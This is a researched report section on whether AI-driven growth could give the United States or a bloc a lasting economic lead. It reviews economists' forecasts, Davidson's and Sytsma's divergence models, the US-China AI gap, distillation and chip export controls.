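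Acemoglu's judgement that AI could not yet do many tasks reliably soon became outdated, as the jump in Remote Labor Index scores since 2025 shows. Adding up tasks and savings, as he did, would give a larger answer with today's AI, so his method isn't necessarily wrong. But his figure of 0.07 should not be used as a forecast for the next 25 years, which he did not set out to predict. At the other extreme, the economist Anton Korinek has modelled an economy with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. Acemoglu and Korinek could both be right, because they had different kinds of AI in mind.

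### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues wanted to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics, so they asked people to forecast the US economy under the same assumptions about AI. The project came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or in AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

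Each person gave probabilities for three scenarios describing what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone was using it:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
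- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in US output, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario. The last column shows the median low and high estimates for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario. Forecasters saw a 10% chance that growth would be below their low estimate and a 10% chance that it would be above their high one.

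| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if rapid | Range for 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median is close to explosive growth, even two decades after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. The economists' rapid forecast is lower than average US growth from 1951 to 1973, which was just over 4%, though the population was also growing faster then. To explain their forecast, they wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

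The economists' forecasts imply that AI would raise the US share of world output only modestly. Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy in 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast. If the US economy were 25% larger today and every other economy stayed the same size, its share of world output would be about 17.6% instead of 14.6%, a gain of three percentage points. The AI experts' forecasts imply a larger gain, since their rapid scenario adds 2.3 percentage points to annual growth by the late 2040s.

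Karger and colleagues then broke down the spread in the economists' forecasts by source. For growth up to 2030, about 84% of the spread came from uncertainty within each economist's own answers, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. For 2050, the last two figures were 19% and 0.3%. So almost all the disagreement among economists was about what capable AI would do to the economy. An earlier analysis by Cunningham, which compared published views, had concluded the opposite: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

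The 0.3% partly reflects how little the economists expect AI to affect growth. Their median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. Because the gap is so small, two economists can disagree completely about the future of AI and still give similar forecasts for output. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have pictured the same scenario differently, especially when it came to robots, and some of those differences would count as disagreement about economics.

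AI capabilities have advanced quickly since the survey opened, and the economists might now think the rapid scenario much more likely. Even so, their growth forecasts would change little. If we treat their medians as averages, raising the scenario's probability from 14% to 50% would lift expected growth in the late 2040s from 2.5% to about 2.9%. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than these economists did, and its economic forecasts were much the same.

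Three things limit how far these results can be trusted. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. The survey showed charts of past growth next to the questions, which may have pulled answers towards past rates. More fundamentally, economists have no record of forecasting what happens when machines can do most jobs, because it has never happened. Their caution draws on experience with earlier technologies, which left plenty of tasks that only people could do.

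### Whether organisations and institutions set the pace

The economists' written reasons resemble an argument that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because there are several stages and each can only happen so fast. A new method first has to become a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their jobs, procedures and legal arrangements around it.

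In a later post on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because a better model does not remove the obstacles outside it. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from not replacing it is obvious. For the same reason, they doubt that self-accelerating AI research would transform the economy quickly.

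With a third author, they have since given more weight to the possibility of fast progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to track how close AI is to automating its own research. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials take years. They argue that the next step is to ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

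They also think AI is improving much faster at tasks with a clear right answer than at open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This fits the pattern inside AI companies. Progress on coding and mathematics may therefore make AI seem closer to taking over less clearly defined jobs than it is.

The argument is convincing for hospitals, courts and power grids, where a newcomer can't ignore the rules, but weaker for industries in which a new company can start from scratch. A software firm that runs mostly on AI has no old workforce to reorganise, and it can take customers from firms that are slow to change. Institutions can also move quickly under pressure. A government that feared losing a war or falling behind a rival might approve in months what normally takes years.

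More importantly for the world order, AI could still bring about a historic shift by the 2050s if it took 25 years to spread through the economy, as a technology like electricity might. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a strong reason to doubt a transformation by 2030, but a much weaker reason to doubt one by 2055, and they deliberately avoid describing a world that far ahead.

### What the economic data show so far

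US growth figures look ordinary so far. Output grew by 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025, output per hour by 1.9% and total factor productivity by 1.0%, according to Karger and colleagues. In the second half of the 1990s, information technology arguably added about 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The economists in the survey expect AI to add about half as much by 2030. Jones and Tonetti's fast case starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, so the American economy is already growing much more slowly than that case assumes.

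Low adoption explains much of this. Generative AI assisted an estimated 3.35% of work hours in 2024. If it had made those hours 30% more productive, total output per hour would have risen by only 1%, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity. The economists expect the share of assisted hours to reach about 10% by 2030, or 24% with rapid progress. The same 30% gain per assisted hour would then raise overall productivity by roughly 3% or 7% over several years.

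Evidence from the job market is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall among young workers, but it had little to do with whether their employers had adopted AI. Another study found that the overall mix of American occupations had barely changed.

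These data support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that use lags behind capability. They don't show what will happen later, because people who predict explosive growth also expect little effect until AI can replace workers outright, and most of the figures predate the AI agents of 2026. Investment has responded sooner. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had combined capital spending of about $448 billion in 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. That equals roughly 1.5% of US output, although some of the money was spent abroad or on things other than AI. Building data centres adds to a country's output even if the AI they run never makes anyone more productive, so output per hour is a better sign of AI's effect than total growth.

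## How a national lead could grow until rivals cannot catch up

AI-driven growth would shift power only if it stayed uneven, and technological leaders have rarely stayed far ahead, because rivals copied them. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of how fast AI could improve its own software, argues that AI could break this pattern. He thinks that once growth accelerates, the largest economy might leave the rest behind without attacking anyone, though he describes his conclusions as "lightly held".

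### Why accelerating growth favours the largest economy

In recent history most economies have grown roughly exponentially, which means by a steady percentage each year. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays the same, so an economy eight times the size of the other will still be eight times its size a century later.

Davidson expects AGI that can do physical as well as mental work to change this, because growth would accelerate once output could buy more workers. He illustrates this with a formula in which Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is the number of years and k is a constant:

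Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so when the economy doubles, its growth rate doubles too. If k is 0.0005 and two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, the leader initially grows at 3% a year and the follower at 2%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
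| 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 4% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 8% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 98% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output a few months later, so the last row shouldn't be taken literally. The follower always stays 16.7 years behind the leader on the same path, reaching an output of 60 in year 17 and 600 in year 47. The gap in output widens so quickly because the leader grows much more in its latest 16.7 years than in the 16.7 years before. Davidson calculates that economies would have to be doubling every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all the world's output in this way. He thinks they could eventually double in weeks.

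The weak point is the rule that bigger economies grow faster. China, for example, grew faster than the larger American economy for decades. The rule makes sense only if each country's growth depends entirely on its own output, but countries buy machines from each other and copy each other's ideas.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

If countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. Suppose the two countries in the example each grew at a rate set by their combined output. Both would start at 5% a year, and their shares would stay at 60% and 40%. After ten years the leader would produce 120, compared with 86 if it had cut itself off. Isolation would therefore reduce the leader's output in that year by 29%, while raising its share only from 60% to 63%.

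A country with less than half of world output would do worse still. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% at market exchange rates. If it stopped trading and all other countries formed a bloc, the bloc's larger economy would grow faster. With the same k as before, America's share would fall to 10% in 20 years.

So the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else combined. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by developing AGI first, although a rise in share like Britain's after 1700 would take it only to half. He also says the United States and its allies together already have more than half, but that depends on the measure. At purchasing power parity, the United States and the European Union together have only about 29%.

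Even a country with over half of world output would struggle to make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on suppliers in many other countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the others. He considers gradual separation more likely, because the leader's growth would slow but its output would never have to fall. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss.

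His example works because everyone's output falls by the same proportion. If the leader's output fell to a third while the others, who could still trade among themselves, fell only to two-thirds, a leader with 60% of world output would drop to 43%, and the others would become the larger bloc. Whether a leader could cut itself off and stay ahead depends on which side controls the parts that are hardest to replace.

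### Copying

Davidson is most worried about copying, because followers can study products that the leader had to invent. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A leader could keep more secrets, but its companies would still want to sell chips, robots and access to AI, and buyers can learn from them.

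Davidson also expects AI to spread the new industries to other countries. If the United States led in AGI, it would have abundant mental labor, but most of the world's factories and manual workers would still be elsewhere. An American AI system might teach workers at a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots there. American companies would compete to make such deals. Washington could ban the deals, but the companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

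To keep up, followers would have to copy faster and faster as growth accelerated. Suppose that, in the example of the two countries, copying has cut the follower's lag from 16.7 years to one by year 30. The leader's share would then be 57% instead of 86%. But if the lag were still a year in year 33, the leader's share would be 80%. Copying fast enough seems possible if followers had AI almost as good as the leader's. If they had to rely on human engineers, taking a product apart and learning to make it could take months or years, and by then the leader would have moved on.

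*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI race in which the follower starts six months behind. It separates two measures of a lead. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. Copying can make the catch-up time much shorter than the lag, so a country two years behind might need only a few months to draw level if the leader paused.

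### Whether a winning bloc would hold together

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might split. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of world output. If 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that the members might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that no smaller group could use as a reason to leave. Davidson also argues that if the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. This second reply doesn't apply to an alliance, which Davidson thinks is the most likely to try to outgrow the rest of the world.

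He concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had over half of world output, accepted lower output for a time, acted as one and worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also try to outgrow the rest. He remains "pretty unsure" whether copying by other countries would prevent an American-led bloc from passing 90% of world output.

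The world order would already have changed by the time a single country met Davidson's first condition, producing over half of world output. For the United States, that would mean rising from 25% to over 50%, about three times the eight-point shift that would count as historic. Davidson's formula explains how such a lead could become permanent, but the lead itself would have to come from something else, such as getting AGI years before anyone else.

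### Factories that copy themselves, and space

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it had a temporary monopoly on the best AI and owned $1 trillion of factories and machines, while everyone else's were worth about $400 trillion. If the company's machines could build copies of themselves every month, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion in nine months. Davidson estimates that such machines would initially double about once a year. At that rate, nine doublings would take nine years, giving rivals much longer to develop their own AI. He originally thought the company would probably fail. He now thinks it has a better chance, because the race would probably start after a software intelligence explosion, and much better AI could design faster-growing machines.

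A leader could also claim resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all the others. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system. Even if it couldn't, space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country briefly had 90% of world output because of its technology. On Earth, the others would catch up once technology stopped improving, but they couldn't if the leader had already taken 90% of the solar system's energy. *How to make the future better* gives this possibility as a reason to agree on rules for space early.

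It is much less clear that this could happen by the 2050s. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* puts the start of a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the sun, 10 to 35 years away, but that is a guess about a technology nobody has begun to build. Another question in the same discussion is whether reaching space first would add any advantage, or whether growth on Earth would already have decided who leads.

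### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson treats each economy as a single number. Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American policy research organisation, built a more detailed model to find out when a lead in AGI would fade and when it would keep growing. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines such an advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. The definition concerns resources, and a country with such an advantage might not use it against others. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might not always work.

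Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how good each bloc's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how much of its economy's work AI does.
- **Hardware:** how many chips, data centres and power supplies it has to run AI on.

Copying and investment by the follower tend to close these gaps, but each gap can also widen the others. Better AI is useful for more jobs, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise income, which pays for more hardware.

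The gaps can therefore keep widening even if AI never improves itself. The model measures them on a logarithmic scale, where a gap of 1 means the leader has about 2.7 times as much as the follower. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are both 1, and copying alone would close each by 20% a year. If each gap also adds 30% of its own size to the other every year, both grow by 10% a year. If each adds only 10%, both shrink by 10% a year. In general, the gaps widen when the product of the two effects (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 in the first example) exceeds the product of the two closing rates (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Sytsma calls this loop, in which each gap widens the other, the development flywheel.

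The flywheel soon runs short of hardware, because a country can't use more AI than it has chips to run. A second loop can then take over, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses more AI, learns from using it and earns more. This second loop depends heavily on how much the leader invests. Suppose copying closes the technology gap by 10% a year and the hardware gap would otherwise shrink by 20% a year. The learning rate is the amount that a deployment gap of 1 adds to the technology gap each year, and Sytsma considers rates from 0 to 1.

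Under Sytsma's condition for economies that invest quickly, a leader that put 10% of its income into AI hardware would need a learning rate above 0.1 for its lead to keep growing. That 10% is his upper limit and represents something like wartime mobilisation. At 5%, the leader would need a learning rate of 0.3. At 1.5%, roughly the share of US output that the five largest American technology investors spent in 2025, it would need 1.2, which is outside his range. In this example, the hardware loop would keep the lead growing only if the leader invested considerably more than 1.5% or its lead faded more slowly.

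### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the real values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different ones. In each run the leader had an extra advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. He also compared economies where investment responds quickly to new opportunities with those where it responds slowly. The table shows the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest advantages.

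| Initial advantage | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer advantage hardly affects whether the gap closes, but it makes an extreme gap more likely. At the top of Sytsma's range, a 24-month advantage can put the leader's technology about seven times ahead, before counting the feedback between the gaps.

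A 100-fold gap in income between two large blocs would be far outside historical experience. If they started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire output. But the model compares income per person, so the leader's total income would be only about 25 times that of a follower with four times as many people.

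The results split sharply between modest and extreme gaps. In runs where the gap widened but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. If the two blocs had equal populations, that would give it 56.5% of their combined output. Lowering the threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold would raise the share of extreme results by only about one percentage point.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) included a technology lead that reinforced itself, as it might during a software intelligence explosion. Another 80 depended mainly on the hardware loop, and two on the flywheel alone. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. A few runs reached that gap in three years.

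### Why the shares are not probabilities

The shares of 39% to 62% depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as the chance of economic dominance. One choice matters more than the others. He sets how fast the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself by drawing a number evenly between −0.30 and 0.50. If the number is negative, copying gradually closes the gap, and if it is positive, the existing gap makes itself wider. Positive numbers cover 0.50 of the 0.80 range, so about 62.5% of runs start by assuming that a technology lead reinforces itself.

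In the model, all of those runs diverge, so this assumption accounts for more than three-quarters of the diverging runs. Among the remaining runs, in which copying closes the technology gap, slightly more than half converge.

The published counts make it possible to test a different assumption. About 2,500 runs would have had a positive number, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a 100-fold gap. About 1,500 would have had a negative number, and 82 of them (5%) reached that gap. The table combines these two rates for different views about self-reinforcing technology and keeps the rest of the model unchanged.

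| Chance that a technology lead reinforces itself | Share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

The other ranges are also largely guesses, so these figures aren't probabilities either. Sytsma says there is no precedent for estimating the learning rate or the rate at which better technology leads to wider use, so he lets both vary between 0 and 1. He also draws each number independently, although if technology is easy to copy, deployment probably is too.

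The upper limit of 0.50 is itself speculative. Sytsma starts with Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. He assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed would survive copying. Multiplying 1.4 by 3 (the increase from one to four times the speed), one-half and one-quarter gives about 0.53, which he rounds down.

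He also seems to use the result inconsistently. The calculation gives an amount added to the technology gap each year, but he uses that number in the model as the gap's growth rate. The two are the same only when the gap is exactly 1. For larger gaps, the model makes the lead grow faster than the calculation supports.

The model also includes nothing to stop a gap from growing forever. Sytsma notes that followers could plausibly catch up faster the further behind they were, because they would have more to copy. In that case, some of the runaway gaps would level off, though possibly at a very large size.

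Sytsma writes in his article that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". His simulations show that economic dominance is possible under many combinations of assumptions. But in nearly all the extreme cases technology leads reinforce themselves, and in every case AI can replace human labour completely. Both assumptions are exceptional by the standards of past technologies. He says elsewhere that the results are not calibrated forecasts.

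### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. He took the runs in which the gap had reached 100-fold and restarted them from the five-fold point with one of two policies. Denial slows the leader's AI research and limits its hardware. Containment makes it harder for the leader to spread its AI through other markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold through year 20.

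| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial usually works when the lead depends on hardware and income, because it weakens several parts of the loop at once. It usually fails when technology reinforces itself, partly because Sytsma assumed a policy that lowers the technology gap's own growth rate by only 0.06. A gap growing at 0.25 would still grow at 0.19. A harsher policy could do better. The 92.8% figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

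Acting earlier helped, especially in runs where technology reinforced itself. In those runs, strong denial that began early prevented an extreme gap about 25% of the time. Sytsma concludes that a policy's timing may matter more than its strength, but the evidence for that is mixed. When technology did not reinforce itself, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

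To deny the leader anything, a follower with a fifth of its income would need to control something the leader could not quickly replace, such as the machines that make advanced chips, or have allies who did. Sytsma's model has no allies or other third parties, so it can't show whether such a coalition would form. A leader that saw one forming would also have time to find other suppliers, especially if it became five times as rich as the follower before anyone acted.

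### If people still do some of the work

Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe never hold the leader back in the model. Sytsma also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want.

In an appendix, Sytsma considers AI that is a good but imperfect substitute for people. Using more AI raises output less while people still do much of the work, but the gain recovers as AI takes over the work. He concludes that a decisive economic advantage would still be possible.

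That check does not cover work that requires both people and AI. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, as in the construction example. When AI contributes as much labour as people do, 1% more AI raises the effective workforce by about 0.5%. When it contributes nine times as much, 1% more AI raises it by only about 0.1%. A leader would gain less and less from using more AI, so it would find it much harder to widen its lead over a follower that used less.

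The income gap between countries could still widen without full automation, or even without a lead in technology. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, modelled a rich country and a poorer one with access to the same "robots", a term that includes AI. The rich country uses more robots because its workers are paid more, so replacing them saves more money. It therefore gains more when robots improve. Investors may also move money out of the poorer country to build robots in the rich one. If robots mainly replace unskilled workers, the price of the poorer country's exports may also fall, which could leave it permanently worse off.

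The effects are much smaller than in Sytsma's simulations. The Council of Economic Advisers cites estimates from this research that AI would raise US output by 4.7% to 19.5% in the long run. Even if the United States gained 19.5% and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise only from 14.6% to about 17%. The model is also more about rich and poor countries than about the United States and China. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, largely because China was installing them so quickly.

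*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China and suggests that the early leader may not be the one that pulls away. In the simulation, the United States stays ahead as long as AI mainly helps people work. Once AI agents produce things on their own, growth depends more on how many agents a country has and how capable they are. China then narrows the gap and, under some conditions, overtakes the United States. China's gains depend on the assumption that it would expand its agents quickly. But Sytsma's hardware loop also favours whichever country can build and use AI on the largest scale, even if another country invented it.

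## How quickly AI and its benefits spread between countries

A lead in AI lasts only until rivals copy it, which has so far taken months. Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI data that run to at least December 2025. A runaway lead like those in Davidson's and Sytsma's models would probably require much slower copying or much faster progress.

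### The gap between the United States and China

Some measures put the two countries closer still. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. In May 2023 the gap was 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test (The Next Web, *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). An article in the state-run newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

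These sources even disagree about which country has been ahead. The AI Index says that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025" (quoted in Business Today, 2026), while Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, so a model that tops a single ranking may not lead Epoch AI's index.

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a percentage. The Council of Economic Advisers cites METR's finding that the length of software task AI can complete had doubled every seven months for six years. On that trend, a model seven months behind can handle tasks half as long. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, a model with the same lag could handle tasks only a quarter as long. China's AI could therefore fall further behind in what it can do even if its lag in months stayed the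 same.

The resources behind the models are much less equal. The table combines the AI Index figures with two sources from the summer of 2026: the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* and Patterson and Mallaby's podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | The Next Web, April 2026 |
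| Companies' capital spending on AI in 2026 | $700–800 billion | just over $150 billion | Patterson and Mallaby, August 2026 |
| Employers' share of the world's top AI researchers | 32% | 37% | Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026 |
| Electricity generated (US = 1) | 1 | 2 | Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026 |
| Industrial robots installed (US = 1) | 1 | 9 | The Next Web, April 2026 |

The first row makes China look weaker than it is, because the Chinese state pays for much of the country's technology. Capital spending is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the United States leads about fivefold. Mallaby has read that the Chinese government adds about $60 billion a year, which would reduce the American lead to about three and a half times. The researcher figures are estimates from The Economist. If the trend of the past decade continued, China would have twice as many top researchers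 as the United States by 2028, but the trend may not continue.

The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The figure comes from an Epoch AI dataset that covered only 10% to 20% of the total. It also counts chips by location, so a data centre in Malaysia working for a Chinese company would not count as Chinese. Recent figures for chip output are scarce. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

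Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top, and the United States ranked 24th. Figures for businesses are hard to compare because they cover different uses of AI. In late 2025, the European Central Bank asked more than 5,000 firms about any use of AI, and 71% said they used it at least occasionally, though only 7% used it significantly. The US Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and found about 10% of American firms using it in September 2025.

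### How AI gets from one country to another

Published research lowers the cost of catching up, because a company that learns how a rival trained a model doesn't have to pay for the rival's failed experiments. Open-weight models save even more, because their developers release the trained model itself and anyone with enough chips can run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. A country with no AI company of its own could therefore run a model about as good as the world's best had been four months earlier.

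That may not last. Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, points out that Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models, seem to be giving up on open release.

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. In Mallaby's example, an American company hires expensive materials scientists to help train its model. Once the model is on sale, a Chinese developer can get much of that expertise for the price of querying it. Distillation helps a developer catch up with the better model but is much less useful for overtaking it, since the answers contain only what the better model can already produce.

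tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list distillation among the American contributions to Chinese AI. The others include smuggled chips, espionage, researchers returning from the United States and the use of American models in Chinese research. They want to know how far behind China would be if American companies slowed down. A seven-month lag can't answer that, because part of China's progress comes from the United States and would slow down too. They think distillation deserves the most attention, since it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

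Countries can get the benefits of AI through trade without being able to build it themselves. Only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States in November 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. But foreign customers depend on the seller and its government for access, unlike people who run a model they have downloaded.

Most countries can't afford to build their own leading AI models. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. Training costs for leading models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and if that continued, one would cost about $39 billion to train in 2030. Secrecy is also a growing barrier, because developers who are behind can't copy a model, or train their own on its outputs, if its developer keeps it to itself.

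### What export controls have achieved

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies still stayed within months of the lead. But this does not show what China could do without American chips, because almost all Chinese models were still trained on American hardware, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. Companies had bought chips before the rules took effect, smuggled them in, or rented them in other countries.

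The US government then loosened the rules before tightening them again. President Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the American chip company Nvidia, arranged for China to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

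This was partly because Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

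Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt casts doubt on the licensing arrangement. Had sales continued at that rate, they would have come to about 6% of Chinese companies' annual capital spending on AI, so losing them is probably less serious for those companies than losing access to chips abroad.

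A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes after that access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Anyone exporting or transferring advanced American chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of the government's measure of chip performance. An H200 counts as 15,832 units, so this is only about 760 chips.
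- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for buyers that have headquarters in the United States.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is gone. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to ration chips worldwide, and the Trump administration never enforced it.

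The rule could still change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

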